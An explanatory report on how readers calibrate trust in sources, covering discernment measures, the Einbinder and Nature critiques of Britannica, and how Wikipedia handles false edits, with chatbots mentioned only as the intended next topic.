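# How publics learned to judge encyclopedias, newspapers and search engines, and what carries over to chatbots

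## What calibrated trust is and how it is measured

Most of what adults believe about history, medicine or current events comes from sources they have never checked. Encyclopedias, newspapers and search engines have long supplied much of it. Since late 2022, chatbots, programs built on large language models that answer questions in conversation, have supplied some of it too. Philosophers, psychologists and engineers who study trust call it calibrated when it closely matches a source's actual record. Whether long use gave the public calibrated trust in the older sources, and whether it could do the same for chatbots, are empirical questions. Answering them requires defining a few terms first.

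Relying on sources one has not checked is often rational, as the philosopher Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence*. Hardwig listed things he believed without having the evidence himself, among them that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because its carburetor needed rebuilding. He might have gathered the evidence for one or two of these beliefs, but nobody can gather it for all of them because, as Almassi (2007) notes in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, the world is too large and our time and intellect are too limited. Hardwig argued that a person has good reason to believe something when they have good reason to think that others have good reasons to believe it. So a reader who cannot assess the evidence on lung cancer has to assess whoever reports it, and people can do that well or badly.

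### Trust, reliance and reliability

A source's reliability is the share of its claims, on a given kind of question, that are true. Trust is the reader's attitude toward the source. In *On trusting chatbots* (2025), the philosopher P.D. Magnus uses "trust" in its plainest sense, which is taking a source at its word. For example, a shopper trusts a retailer's website when they read there that a product is out of stock and believe it. Reliance is the action that may follow, such as ordering from another shop.

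Trust and reliance usually go together, but not always. A lost driver may follow directions she half distrusts because she has no others, and a patient may believe the doctor and still not take the pills. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, a review of research on how people use automated systems, distinguish misuse, relying on a machine in conditions it cannot handle, from disuse, rejecting abilities it has. For sources of information, the matching errors are over-reliance, accepting a source's wrong answers, and under-reliance, rejecting its right ones. Over-reliance gets more attention, probably because it leaves a visible mistake, while a person who disbelieves something true often just goes on not knowing it.

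The strict definition of calibrated trust also comes from research on automation. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a study of automated driving, describes it as trust that corresponds exactly with a system's abilities and performance, an idea the study traces to Muir (1987). That is a lot to ask of a newspaper reader, so a looser definition is more useful here, in which trust is calibrated if it rises and falls with reliability. A reader who ranks ten newspapers in the right order but trusts all ten less than they deserve meets the looser standard and fails the strict one.

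### Sources, topics and single claims

A reader's trust can reflect differences in reliability between sources, so that they believe a careful reference work more than a careless one. It can also reflect differences between topics within one source. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) give the example of Joan, who is generally reliable about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. They add that such fine adjustment takes mental effort, and that people often rely on a general impression instead.

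A reader's estimate of a source's overall accuracy can be correct and still mislead her on particular subjects. Suppose a reference work is right on 95 of 100 questions about geography and 75 of 100 about recent politics. A reader who uses it equally for both and expects it to be right 85% of the time is correct about its overall accuracy, but she trusts it too little on geography and too much on recent politics.

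Calibrating trust in a single claim is even harder, because the claim is either true or false and has no rate of truth for trust to match. Readers have to judge it by what they can see, such as a footnote, a hedge, an odd date or the name at the top. Any visible feature that a reader takes as a sign of reliability is a credibility cue. A cue is useful only if claims that have it are true more often than claims that don't, and readers can seldom check this.

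### Five ways of checking a claim

In *On Trusting Wikipedia*, Magnus (2009) described five ways people decide whether to believe something they read online. He thought the list was complete or nearly so, and illustrated each way with a reader named Alice.

Readers can judge a claim by the *authority* of its source. Suppose Alice reads an account of a concert on a fan site run by Bob, who says he was there. If she has good reason to think he was there and is honest, she has good reason to believe him. A mutual friend might vouch for him, or he might show her his ticket stub. She can judge institutions the same way. She believes that Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn is dead because the *New York Times* reported it and she thinks the paper is accurate about deaths. This check is only as reliable as her background beliefs, and if all she knows about Bob comes from his site, she has very little basis for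 judging him.

*Plausible style.* A man called George says on his web page that he has a doctorate in physics. If he writes like a physicist, that is some reason to believe him about physics; if he writes like a high-school student, that is a reason not to. Magnus means a subtler check than the items on a librarian's checklist. He cites tests by Frické and Fallis of easily inspected markers, such as advertising or a copyright notice, which found university websites no more reliable than commercial ones on the questions asked. Judging by style works because people who learn to talk like an expert usually learn some of the subject too, and it fails where style and knowledge aren't linked in this way.

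Readers can check whether a claim is plausible. If Alice reads that a conspiracy of Idaho potato farmers arranged the death of Princess Diana, she should not believe it, even on a site she otherwise trusts. The check is mostly useful for rejecting wild claims. Plausibility is only weak evidence that a claim is true, since anyone with some imagination can invent a plausible falsehood.

In a track-record check, Alice, who knows a little physics, compares what George says with the part she knows. If he gets that right, she trusts him more on the rest. Magnus calls this "calibration", a word that has a wider meaning in this report. The check fails when the claims a reader can check are unlike the ones she can't. Magnus imagines an evil twin who knows exactly what you know and wants to deceive you. The twin would be right about everything you could test and might lie about everything else. In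 a more ordinary case, George has read the same few magazine articles as Alice and made up the rest.

A patient facing surgery can cross-check the advice by asking a second doctor. If the first made an uncommon mistake, or was unusually keen on operating, the second will probably disagree. Magnus calls this "sampling". It doesn't help when both doctors rely on the same faulty test, or when ten websites have copied from one.

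The track-record check comes closest to measuring reliability directly, but it needs more data than most readers collect. A source that is right 80 percent of the time will pass five independent tests in a row about one time in three, compared with about three times in four for a source that is right 95 percent of the time. Five correct answers are therefore weak evidence of which kind of source it is. Cross-checking requires less knowledge of the subject, but it assumes that the sources err independently, which the reader also has to know. Magnus holds that Wikipedia frustrates all five checks to some degree, and that chatbots frustrate many of them.

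### Are people built to check?

Sperber and colleagues claim that such checks come from mental mechanisms for *epistemic vigilance*, which guard against misinformation from other people and probably evolved along with human communication. They reason that other people are wrong no more often than we are and know things we do not, so even blind trust in their competence would generally benefit us. But their interests differ from ours, and sometimes a lie serves them best. If listeners had no defence, listening could do them more harm than good. People go on listening, so they must be able to adjust their trust well enough to benefit overall.

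Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people don't expect a collision but still loosely watch one another, mostly without noticing, and look harder when someone lurches. They divide vigilance into attention to the source and attention to the content. Magnus's scheme fits this division fairly well, since authority, style and track record concern the source, and plausible content concerns the claim.

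The best evidence that people monitor their sources comes from children. Three-year-olds already prefer informants who have been accurate before, and by four they can predict that an incompetent informant will do worse. Older experiments suggested instead that people believe first and doubt second. Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues taught people invented facts about Hopi words, distracted them while marking some of the facts as false, and found that they later remembered those as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care whether "a Monishna is a star". When other researchers used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", participants no longer believed them automatically.

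The philosopher Michaelian was not persuaded. In *The Evolution of Testimony* (2013), he separates bare vigilance, which is being on the lookout for deception, from effective vigilance, which is actually catching it. People are plainly on the lookout, but in decades of lie-detection experiments their average accuracy is only about 54 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This is partly because they watch for the wrong things. In a survey across 75 countries, 64 percent said that liars look away, but only five of the 46 studies in one review found that liars avert their gaze more than honest people do. In the experiments with children, the experimenters had either told them which informant was unreliable or let them watch it make mistakes, so the results do not show that children can spot an unknown liar. Michaelian concludes that testimony is reliable mainly because most people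 are honest most of the time. Sperber replies in *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013) that speakers are honest, to a large extent, because listeners would otherwise catch them.

The dispute applies only partly to readers of encyclopedias and newspapers. Lie-detection experiments typically show people videotaped statements by strangers, whereas readers can't see a writer's demeanor. Michaelian also confines his case to honesty, while many errors in reference works are honest mistakes. And he accepts that children turn away from an informant whose errors they have seen. The evidence suggests that people can use a track record when they have one, but judge poorly when they rely on a speaker's manner. Michaelian's main point still matters, because if a source is mostly right for reasons unrelated to its readers' judgment, their trust may match its reliability even if they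 have no skill at judging sources.

Sperber and colleagues are pessimistic about how well whole populations judge sources. People vet a speaker in front of them far better than a reputation that has passed through thousands of people. Many accept a reputation mainly because others have, so they are cross-checking against opinions that aren't independent.

### Discernment, and what one number hides

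To measure calibration on single claims, researchers show people claims already established as true or false and ask which ones they believe. Discernment is the share of true claims a person accepts minus the share of false claims they accept. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, explain why both shares are necessary. Many studies had shown people only false claims, and someone who believes nothing gets a perfect score on such a test.

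By this measure, people do fairly well with news. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 303 results from 67 articles, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large gap. They were also slightly better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news. Both findings depend on which news items the researchers chose. Most studies took their false stories from fact-checking sites, which may favour obvious falsehoods. In three papers that collected recent headlines automatically, participants were worse at telling true news from false and tended to believe too much.

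A reader's discernment score can rise even as she judges fewer claims correctly. Suppose she sees 100 claims, of which 80 are true, and accepts 72 of the true claims and 10 of the 20 false ones. Her discernment is the share of true claims she accepts minus the share of false ones she accepts, or 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. She judges 82 claims correctly, because she accepts 72 true ones and rejects 10 false ones. After a lesson in spotting misinformation, she accepts 60 of the true claims and 5 of the false ones. Her discernment rises to 0.50, but she now judges only 75 claims correctly.

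| | True claims accepted (of 80) | False claims accepted (of 20) | Discernment | Right verdicts (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 72 | 10 | 0.40 | 82 |
| After the lesson | 60 | 5 | 0.50 | 75 |
| Someone who believes everything | 80 | 20 | 0.00 | 80 |

After the lesson, she rejects five more of the 20 false claims, but also twelve more of the 80 true ones. Her discernment has gone up because it gives the false claims as a group the same weight as the true ones. But she is wrong more often, and now does worse than a person who believes every claim.

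The measured effect of the lesson depends on the share of claims that are true. With 50 true claims and 50 false ones, the same habits would give 70 right verdicts before the lesson and 75 after, so the lesson would look like a success. It breaks even when 62.5 percent of the claims are true, and above that share it reduces the number of right verdicts. Guay and colleagues and Pfänder and Altay both stress that true stories far outnumber false ones in real news diets. A lesson that improves accuracy in a balanced test may therefore reduce it when people read everyday news.

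Counting correct verdicts is not neutral either, because it treats every error as equally bad. The lesson is worthwhile if a false belief does more than 2.4 times the harm of a missed truth (twelve divided by five). That could easily be true for drug doses but is hard to believe for film release dates. Guay and colleagues ask researchers to state such weights before running an experiment. They also recommend reporting the effects on true and false claims separately, whether or not the difference between them changes.

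Discernment can also change either because the reader has become better at telling true claims from false ones or because she has become more reluctant to accept claims in general. In *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, Gawronski, Nahon and Ng recommend separating these causes with a method from the psychology of perception. It is based on a model in which each claim seems more or less believable to the reader, true claims seem more believable on average, and she accepts any claim that exceeds a certain threshold of believability. The distance between the average true claim and the average false one, in standard deviations, is called d′. The height of the threshold, measured from the midpoint between the two averages, is called c.

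If the impressions follow the usual bell curves, the d′ of the reader in the example rises only from 1.28 to 1.35, while her threshold climbs from −0.64 to zero. The lesson barely improved her ability to tell true from false. It mostly taught her blanket scepticism, so that she believes everything less, whether it is true or false. Real interventions can do this too. Gawronski and colleagues cite a reanalysis of games meant to protect players against misinformation that found such a rise in the threshold, and Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) raise a similar worry in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*.

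The same person's threshold can also differ from claim to claim. Pfänder and Altay found no evidence that people are worse at telling true stories from false ones when the stories suit their politics. But people were more likely to doubt stories that went against their politics, whether true or false.

Wariness does the most harm when the source is good. Suppose a source is right 95 times in 100, and a cautious reader accepts 57 of its 95 true claims and one of its five false ones. His discernment is 0.60 minus 0.20, or 0.40, the same as the first reader's before her lesson. But only 61 of his verdicts are right, and he would have got 95 right by believing everything. This is under-reliance. If all errors count the same, doubting some claims is better than believing them all only when the reader's rate of doubting false claims, divided by his rate of doubting true ones, is greater than the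 odds that a claim is true. For a source that is right 80 times in 100, those odds are four to one. The first reader's ratio was five before her lesson, which was just high enough, but it fell to three afterwards. For a source that is right 95 times in 100, the odds are nineteen to one, and the cautious reader's ratio is two.

Survey questions such as "How much do you trust X?" do not measure whether trust is calibrated. They record a person's overall attitude to X across all topics but not how reliable X is, so the same high score could reflect good judgement about one source and over-reliance on another. The answers provide some evidence about calibration only when someone compares them, across many sources, with a separate measure of quality. Research cited by Pfänder and Altay made this comparison and found that people's trust in news outlets correlated strongly with fact-checkers' ratings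 in the United States and Europe.

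## Printed encyclopedias and the 2005 comparison of Britannica with Wikipedia

Before the web, families often looked things up at home in a printed encyclopedia. The best known in English was the *Encyclopædia Britannica*, which first appeared in Edinburgh in 1768. By 1974 it was in its fifteenth edition, with 43 million words in 30 volumes. No buyer could check a meaningful share of that. Wolfe, who examined the new edition's coverage of Canada in *Essays, New & Selected*, doubted that anyone alive could competently assess an entire encyclopedia. Buyers had to rely on credibility cues, which publishers supplied in large numbers.

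### What a buyer could go by

The most respectable cue was the list of contributors. Albert Einstein wrote Britannica's article on space-time, and Encyclopædia Britannica's *Fatally Flawed* (2006), a reply to critics, counted more than 110 Nobel laureates among the encyclopedia's contributors. A Board of Editors ranked above the contributors. *EB's Editor*, a Dartmouth Alumni Magazine profile of the man who ran Britannica, named several board members, including a former editor of *The Economist*, and called the encyclopedia the most authoritative in the world.

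The money spent on an encyclopedia was another cue to its quality. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Further Mention* (1974) reported that Britannica's fifteenth edition had cost $32 million, and Wolfe notes that the company's president called it the greatest publishing event in history. The long line of earlier editions and the backing of other trusted names also encouraged trust. In the 1890s *The Times* of London promoted the encyclopedia and sold it on easy instalments, though according to The Spectator's *Exploding the EB* (1964), someone remarked that the encyclopedia was out of date.

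*Encyclopedic Anxiety*, a chapter on quarrels over reference works, describes how encyclopedia salesmen implied that parents who didn't buy a set were holding their child back at school and in life. Between 1940 and 1970, some publishers sold so aggressively that the US Federal Trade Commission fined several of them for violating its orders.

Independent advice on encyclopedias came mostly from librarians. Kenneth Kister, who taught library science, published buying guides, and in 1994 he graded three large American sets on ten topics. For accuracy, *Collier's* and Britannica each averaged 92 percent and the *Americana* 95. The scores were close, and ten topics is a tiny sample of a work with tens of thousands of articles. Kister recommended *Collier's*, mainly for its writing, presentation and ease of use. Newspapers and magazines helped less. Einbinder, the critic discussed below, complained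 that they gave pages every week to new novels and biographies but very little space to encyclopedias.

These cues probably had some value, since a publisher that hires specialists and pays editors to check their work should make fewer mistakes than one that doesn't. But most of the cues applied to the whole set, and even a famous signature covered only one article. Readers couldn't tell from the page whether the article on space-time deserved more trust than the one on camels. A famous name also didn't guarantee accuracy. A Malayalam encyclopedia that was largely a translation of a Britannica title won an Indian publishers' award in 2004, but a consumer court banned its sale because it contained so many factual errors.

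### Einbinder's case against Britannica

People had attacked Britannica before, usually for bias. In 1903 Thaddeus Oglesby published a book defending the American South against the encyclopedia. In the 1940s Joseph McCabe found that its article on eunuchs no longer included facts about church choirs, and he set out to show that Catholic pressure had changed the encyclopedia. He did this by comparing editions, which a family with a single set could not do.

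Harvey Einbinder, a consulting physicist, had assumed, as most people did, that Britannica was accurate and reasonably up to date. Then he read the article on Galileo in the 1958 printing. As The New York Review of Books recounted in 1964, the article stated as fact that Galileo had dropped weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa, although Lane Cooper had shown in 1935 that the story was fiction. Einbinder checked other articles, found more mistakes, and published his findings in 1960 and 1961. In *The Tongue-Tied Britannica* (1965), he recalled that he had also promised a book showing how an inadequate reference work had become a national legend. The 390-page book, *The Myth of the Britannica*, came out in 1964.

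Many of the errors Einbinder listed were old. The article on feathers gave their main use as making quill pens, and the one on camels said they stored water in their humps. Franklin Roosevelt's biography stopped at his first term as president, though he won four elections. In an appendix, Einbinder listed 666 articles in the 1963 printing that the publisher had carried over from editions of 1875 to 1911. Britannica had a policy of "continuous revision", and its publishers had said that a specialist reread every article at least once every five years. The Galileo legend remained for 23 years after Cooper's correction, during which specialists should have reread the article at least four times.

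The publisher did not engage with most of this. Robert Hutchins, who chaired Britannica's board, responded to the early articles by saying that Einbinder had disparaged only 90 of the encyclopedia's 42,000 articles, according to the Kirkus review of *The Myth of the Britannica*. That is about 0.2 percent, but it isn't an error rate, because Einbinder hadn't read all 42,000. To estimate one, Hutchins would have had to divide by the number of articles Einbinder had examined, and neither man gave that number. Einbinder went looking for bad articles, so the length of his list shows that the editors had missed many faults, but not how often a reader would meet one.

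An ordinary reader would probably not have noticed the Galileo error, because it would have passed most of the checks that Magnus describes. The story was plausible because it was so well known. Cross-checking might not have helped either, since the rival *Columbia Encyclopedia* still reported that "some say" Galileo had used the tower. Readers could test an encyclopedia's track record by looking up subjects they knew, as Einbinder did, but people mostly use encyclopedias to read about unfamiliar subjects. Readers also could not easily see how old an article was. Einbinder suggested that Britannica date its articles as well as sign them, which would have given readers a useful cue at almost no cost.

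Einbinder spent five years checking Britannica, which few owners of a set would do. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought he had proved his case, but noted that Britannica's profits kept rising, and guessed that buyers cared less about the encyclopedia's accuracy than about having it in the house. Sales figures did not show a fall in the public's opinion of Britannica after 1964, but they are a poor measure of trust, since parents may have bought a set to please a salesman or fill a shelf.

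### The Nature test

The dispute lacked a sample chosen before anyone knew where the errors were. The science journal Nature supplied one in December 2005, in a news article by Jim Giles. By then Britannica was competing with Wikipedia, the free online encyclopedia that anyone can edit, which had been in the news for several embarrassing errors. One Wikipedia article had falsely suggested that a former assistant to Robert Kennedy might have been involved in Kennedy's assassination.

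Nature's reporters each picked 10 to 15 scientific terms from the fields they covered, without first looking at the entries. They dropped terms that Britannica lacked and those where the two entries differed vastly in length. They then sent 50 pairs of articles to experts, one pair to each, without saying which article came from which encyclopedia. The experts looked for factual errors, critical omissions and misleading statements, and 42 of them returned usable reviews. Nature's news team read the reviews and decided which problems to count.

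| | Wikipedia | Britannica |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, omissions and misleading statements | 162 | 123 |
| Serious errors | 4 | 4 |
| Articles with no errors | 4 | 2 |
| Most errors in one article | 19 | 10 |
| Pairs in which it had fewer errors (10 ties) | 10 | 22 |

Wikipedia had 32 percent more errors. Whether that reflects a real difference or the luck of which 42 topics the reporters chose depends on how much articles vary. Working from Nature's data, Magnus gives a mean of 3.9 errors per article for Wikipedia, with a standard deviation of 3.5, and a mean of 3.0 for Britannica, with a standard deviation of 2.4. (Dividing 123 by 42 gives a mean nearer 2.9.)

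The simplest test treats the two sets of articles as separate samples. The standard error of the difference between the means, which is roughly how much that difference would vary by chance, is the square root of 3.5²/42 + 2.4²/42, or about 0.65 errors. The observed gap of about 0.9 is 1.4 times as large, so *t* is about 1.4. If the two encyclopedias were equally error-prone, a gap at least this big in either direction would occur about one time in six. Researchers usually require a probability below one in twenty, which corresponds to a *t* of about 2. By this test, the difference could well be due to chance, but the same figures are also compatible with Wikipedia having two more errors per article, so they don't show that the encyclopedias are equally accurate.

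But this is the wrong test for Nature's design, in which one expert read both articles on a topic. Some topics are hard to write about and some experts are fussy, which can raise both error counts. The reviewer of the Cambrian explosion found 11 errors in one article and 10 in the other. Reagle (2005), in *Nature's Wikipedia and Encyclopedia Britannica Analysis*, found a correlation of 0.574 between the two encyclopedias' error counts across topics. The simple test treats this shared variation as noise. A paired test removes much of it by subtracting Britannica's count from Wikipedia's for each topic and checking whether the average difference is reliably above zero.

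Wikipedia's external peer review page lists the error counts for all 42 pairs, so anyone can run the better test, which compares the two articles in each pair. The average difference is still 0.93 errors, but its standard error falls from 0.65 to about 0.44. That gives a *t* of about 2.1, and the probability of so large a gap by chance is about 4 percent. This is some evidence, though not strong, that Britannica was more accurate on topics like these. The pair of articles on the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev, with 19 errors in Wikipedia and 8 in Britannica, accounts for 11 of the 39 errors in the total gap, and without it *t* drops to 1.8. Britannica had fewer errors in 22 pairs and Wikipedia in 10, with ten ties. A test that ignores the ties and the size of the gaps gives a probability of about 5 percent for so uneven a split.

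The serious errors are even weaker evidence of how the two encyclopedias compare. Each had four, which is so few that the true rate in one could easily have been several times the rate in the other.

None of these figures measures reliability, since the reviewers never counted the claims in each article, and an omission isn't a false claim. Article length also affects the comparison. Steven G. Johnson, a Wikipedia editor, counted about 45,000 words in the Wikipedia articles and 23,000 in Britannica's. By that count, Wikipedia had 3.6 errors per thousand words and Britannica 5.4, which reverses their ranking. However, Johnson couldn't be sure that he had counted the versions the experts read, and Nature had described the entries as roughly equal in length. *Nature study*, an article in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, reported that this discrepancy left him "mystified".

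The spread in quality may matter more than the average to a reader deciding how far to trust an article. Wikipedia had more flawless articles than Britannica but also the two worst, so a reader could infer less about an article's quality from knowing it came from Wikipedia than from knowing it came from Britannica.

### Britannica's objections

In March 2006 Encyclopædia Britannica demanded a full retraction and took out newspaper advertisements attacking the test. Nature answered the complaints and stood by its story.

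Britannica first objected that some of the text wasn't from the encyclopedia. The articles on Dolly the sheep and the scientist Stephen Wolfram came from its yearbooks, and the one on ethanol came from a simpler work for students. Nature replied that it had set out to compare what the two websites offered, and that a search on Britannica's site returned all of these articles. Nature is right that users had no reason to think any of them less reliable, but the test therefore didn't assess the encyclopedia alone. The two sides also disagreed about whether one of the comments on ethanol referred to any Britannica text, and the published exchange doesn't settle it.

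A better objection, which holds for at least some articles, was that reviewers saw only excerpts. The reviewer of the lipid article saw a 350-word introduction to an article of 6,000 words. Nature said that it had compared summaries with summaries and had taken care not to count omissions that were reasonable in a summary. Yet the lipid reviewer made three criticisms, two of them about omissions, and Nature counted three errors in Britannica's article, so it seems to have counted both omissions.

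Britannica also complained that Nature had spliced articles together. For the aldol reaction, a standard reaction in organic chemistry, Nature had combined passages from two Britannica articles. Nature conceded that this might have confused the reviewer, but said that two of the four errors found there were plain errors of fact.

Britannica's complaints about the choice of text were partly justified, but they don't change the result much. Britannica challenged ten pairs because the reviewer had seen a yearbook entry, a students' article, an excerpt or a splice. Those pairs contain 32 Wikipedia errors and 31 Britannica errors. Without them, the totals are 130 errors for Wikipedia and 92 for Britannica, so Wikipedia has 41 percent more errors instead of 32 percent.

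The most damaging charge was that Nature had accepted all its reviewers' claims without checking them. One reviewer marked the correct spelling of the Italian town Crotone as an error. Another gave 1943 as the date of a book that the Library of Congress dates to 1942. Michael Gordin, the historian who reviewed the Mendeleev articles, faulted Wikipedia for calling Mendeleev the 14th child in his family. The Signpost's *Errors remedied* (2006) notes that Gordin's own book gave the same figure, which he attributed to a typographical error.

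Nature accepted that its reviewers had probably made mistakes. But it argued that because they hadn't known which article was which, their mistakes would have hurt both encyclopedias equally and the overall result would stand. This is a good argument, but it supports the result less than Nature suggested. If the reviewers had wrongly counted 40 errors against each encyclopedia, the true counts would be 122 for Wikipedia and 83 for Britannica. The gap would still be 39, but Wikipedia would have 47 percent more errors, and "comes close" would be harder to defend. The argument also assumes that the reviewers couldn't tell the articles apart, and several people commented at the time that the content would probably have revealed which was which.

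Britannica also complained that many of the "errors" were differences of opinion. One reviewer wanted the chemical equation in an article on the Haber process, which makes ammonia. Britannica thought a description in words was enough for general readers, which seems a fair editorial choice. Some of its other defences were weaker. It stood by its description of Bjørn Lomborg, a critic of the environmental movement, as a committed Greenpeace environmentalist, although Lomborg had told Nature in 2003 that his involvement was minimal. Britannica disputed fewer than half of the 123 errors. Even if all its objections were right, its articles still averaged about one and a half uncontested errors each.

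Britannica also objected to how Nature presented its results. It said Nature had failed to separate serious errors from minor ones, but the article had reported them separately. The summary under the headline said that Wikipedia "comes close" to Britannica, and Britannica called this the opposite of what the numbers showed. Nature replied that four errors per article is close to three. Both descriptions fit the figures, which Nature had printed. Britannica had a stronger objection to Nature's decision to withhold the full reports to protect the reviewers' anonymity. Nature released the list of errors it had counted, but outsiders could not check what its journalists had left out.

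Magnus sees no reason to think that the comparison's flaws were fatal or that they favoured Wikipedia. He seems right that they weren't fatal, but at least one did favour Wikipedia, because cutting a 6,000-word article down to its introduction could only hurt Britannica. The objections mostly undermine the figure of three errors per Britannica article, which is probably too high. They don't support the idea that Wikipedia was as accurate as Britannica.

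### From 42 science articles to a general verdict

That idea spread anyway. The Associated Press headline described Wikipedia's science topics as being "as accurate as" Britannica's, and Times Higher Education's *Wikipedia matches Encyclopaedia Britannica for science, peer review finds* (2005) changed "comes close" to "matches". Both kept the word "science", but the magazine *Red Herring* dropped it in "Wikipedia Gets Things Right". History of Information's *The Wikipedia is Rated Nearly as Accurate as Encyclopedia Brittanica* describes a test of the printed Britannica, though Nature had taken the articles from the website. Some reports stressed that Wikipedia had more errors, but according to the Signpost, most treated the result as good news for Wikipedia.

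The 2005 comparison could not support a general verdict because it covered only topics that science reporters might look up. It also excluded topics that only Wikipedia covered and pairs of articles of very unequal length. It provided almost no evidence about articles on politics, local history or popular culture. *Nature* also had a small stake in the outcome. Blackman, in *Nature has Wikipedia in its cites*, pointed out that the journal had long linked to Wikipedia from its online news and had cited it in a print editorial that August.

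The test also drew attention to Britannica's errors. Michael Twidale, an information scientist whom Nature interviewed, expected people to be shocked by how many there were, and said that the supposed gold standard had turned out to be 18-carat. If he was right about the shock, people had been trusting Britannica more than its record justified, though nobody seems to have surveyed readers to find out.

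Two later checks were much smaller and covered only philosophy. In 2006 Magnus had respondents compare entries from the two encyclopedias without knowing which was which. One respondent called Wikipedia's entry on bioethics "bizarre", while another thought its entry on phenomenology was exemplary. Magnus had too few entries to produce meaningful numbers. In 2007 George Bragues examined Wikipedia's entries on seven famous philosophers, without a matching test of Britannica, and found significant omissions but no outright errors. Neither check was enough to establish which encyclopedia was more accurate overall, but both were consistent with the uneven quality in Nature's data.

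By then the original counts were out of date. Wikipedia's volunteers fixed at least 15 of the mistakes before Nature published the list, and by 25 January 2006, 42 days after the article appeared, they had dealt with all of them. Britannica also corrected the errors it accepted. These corrections appeared on the websites but not in the printed sets people already owned.

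## How Wikipedia won readers' trust and how well they judge its articles

Wikipedia's editors fixed every error from Nature's comparison within weeks, but Nature had given them a list. Editors normally have no such list, so a false statement stays in an article until someone notices it. That can take a long time, as a retired newspaper editor discovered in 2005.

### A false biography and a classroom ban

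John Seigenthaler had worked for Robert Kennedy in the early 1960s. On 26 May 2005 an anonymous user created a Wikipedia article about him, which claimed that he had briefly been suspected of involvement in the murders of both Kennedy brothers and that "Nothing was ever proven." It also claimed that Seigenthaler had spent 13 years in the Soviet Union. Three days later a volunteer corrected the spelling of "early" but changed nothing else.

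In *A false Wikipedia 'biography'*, Seigenthaler (2005) complained that the false text about him had stood for 132 days. He counted to 5 October, when Wikipedia's co-founder, Jimmy Wales, had it erased from the site's records. Another visitor had already replaced it on 23 September, so ordinary readers could see it for about 120 days. Hardly any other articles linked to the page, according to The Signpost's *Retired journalist complains about false biography* (2005), which may be why nobody caught the story sooner. Two reference sites that automatically copied Wikipedia kept showing it for three more weeks. A reader who checked all three sites while the text was still on Wikipedia would have found the same false story on each.

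Wales had recently claimed on television that his volunteers corrected mistakes within minutes. The hoaxer was Brian Chase, a manager at a delivery firm in Nashville, who was playing a joke on a co-worker. Page reported in *Author apologizes for fake Wikipedia biography* that Chase had thought Wikipedia was "some sort of 'gag' encyclopedia".

Teachers worried instead that students took Wikipedia too seriously. In early 2007 the history department at Middlebury College in Vermont barred students from citing it. Wales replied that students shouldn't be citing encyclopedias anyway, and that he hoped they weren't citing Britannica either.

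Magnus thought this reply missed how people use the site. Someone who walks to a shelf for Britannica can easily take down a better book too, whereas Wikipedia is a click away and often appears on the first page of search results. Wikipedia also covers many subjects that Britannica leaves out, such as the Polish philosopher Kazimierz Twardowski. People are therefore more likely to look there first than in Britannica, and more likely to look nowhere else.

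A ban on citing Wikipedia spares people from having to judge its articles. But it treats the best and worst articles alike, and a student can obey it while still believing everything she reads there.

### What happens to a false edit

Visitors can edit most Wikipedia articles, and their changes appear at once. The software keeps the old version in a public page history, along with the time of the change and an identifier for the editor. Anyone can restore the earlier text in a click or two, so undoing a bad edit usually takes less effort than writing one.

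New edits also appear in a running list, which some volunteers and automated programs, or bots, watch for vandalism. Pew Research Center's *Wikipedia at 25* reports that approved bots made nearly 40 percent of all edits in 2024, though much of that work was routine, such as updating statistics and repairing links. Volunteers who spot a bad edit can undo it, warn the user who made it and look through that user's other changes. If they only doubt a claim, they can add a "citation needed" tag, which readers see beside it. Editors argue out harder cases on the article's public talk page. A bad edit that volunteers and bots miss stays until a later reader objects to it.

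The Seigenthaler affair led to tighter rules. In December 2005 the English Wikipedia stopped unregistered users from creating articles, though they could still change existing ones, and editors adopted a stricter policy on sources for biographies of living people. Administrators can also limit who may edit a page to prevent abuse. Live Science's *How Accurate Is Wikipedia?* describes an example from 2006, when someone added slanderous comments to the biography of Bill Frist, a US senator, from computers traced to the staff of his political rivals.

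The demand for sources matters most because it shifts the burden of proof. An editor who doubts a claim only needs to show that nobody has supported it, without having to show that it is false. This makes correction much faster, but editors sometimes remove true statements too.

### Planting errors to see who notices

In 2004 Alexander Halavais, an academic, tested Wikipedia by inserting 13 false claims into various articles from one account. Two of them, according to Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006), were that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse, New York, for four years and that Disney's *The Rescuers Down Under* had won an Oscar for film editing. Halavais expected such obscure errors to last for some time, but volunteers removed all 13 within three hours.

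All 13 of Halavais's false claims were removed, but that is weak evidence of how often volunteers notice a single error. One user noticed a problem with one change, looked up the account's other edits, and undid them all. Magnus calls this an association effect. Suppose each false claim has only a one in ten chance of being noticed on its own. The chance that all 13 escape notice is 0.9 to the 13th power, or about 25 percent. So about three times in four, someone will notice at least one, and the other twelve will probably be removed too. We would therefore expect roughly Halavais's result even if most lone errors survived.

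The technology writer Dan Tynan had the opposite experience when he added a harmless made-up detail to an executive's biography. It stayed there for three months, through nearly 200 further edits. Evidently, people can work on an article for a long time without checking the text around their edits.

Magnus (2008), in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia*, tried to measure how editors respond to isolated errors. In November and December 2007 he planted small falsehoods in articles about dead philosophers, spacing them out so that finding one would not expose the rest. He removed any that remained after 48 hours. Some editors still found several at once. After adjusting for this and other complications, he counted 28 falsehoods, of which editors had corrected or flagged 10, or 36 percent. With a sample this small, the underlying rate could easily be anywhere between 20 and 55 percent.

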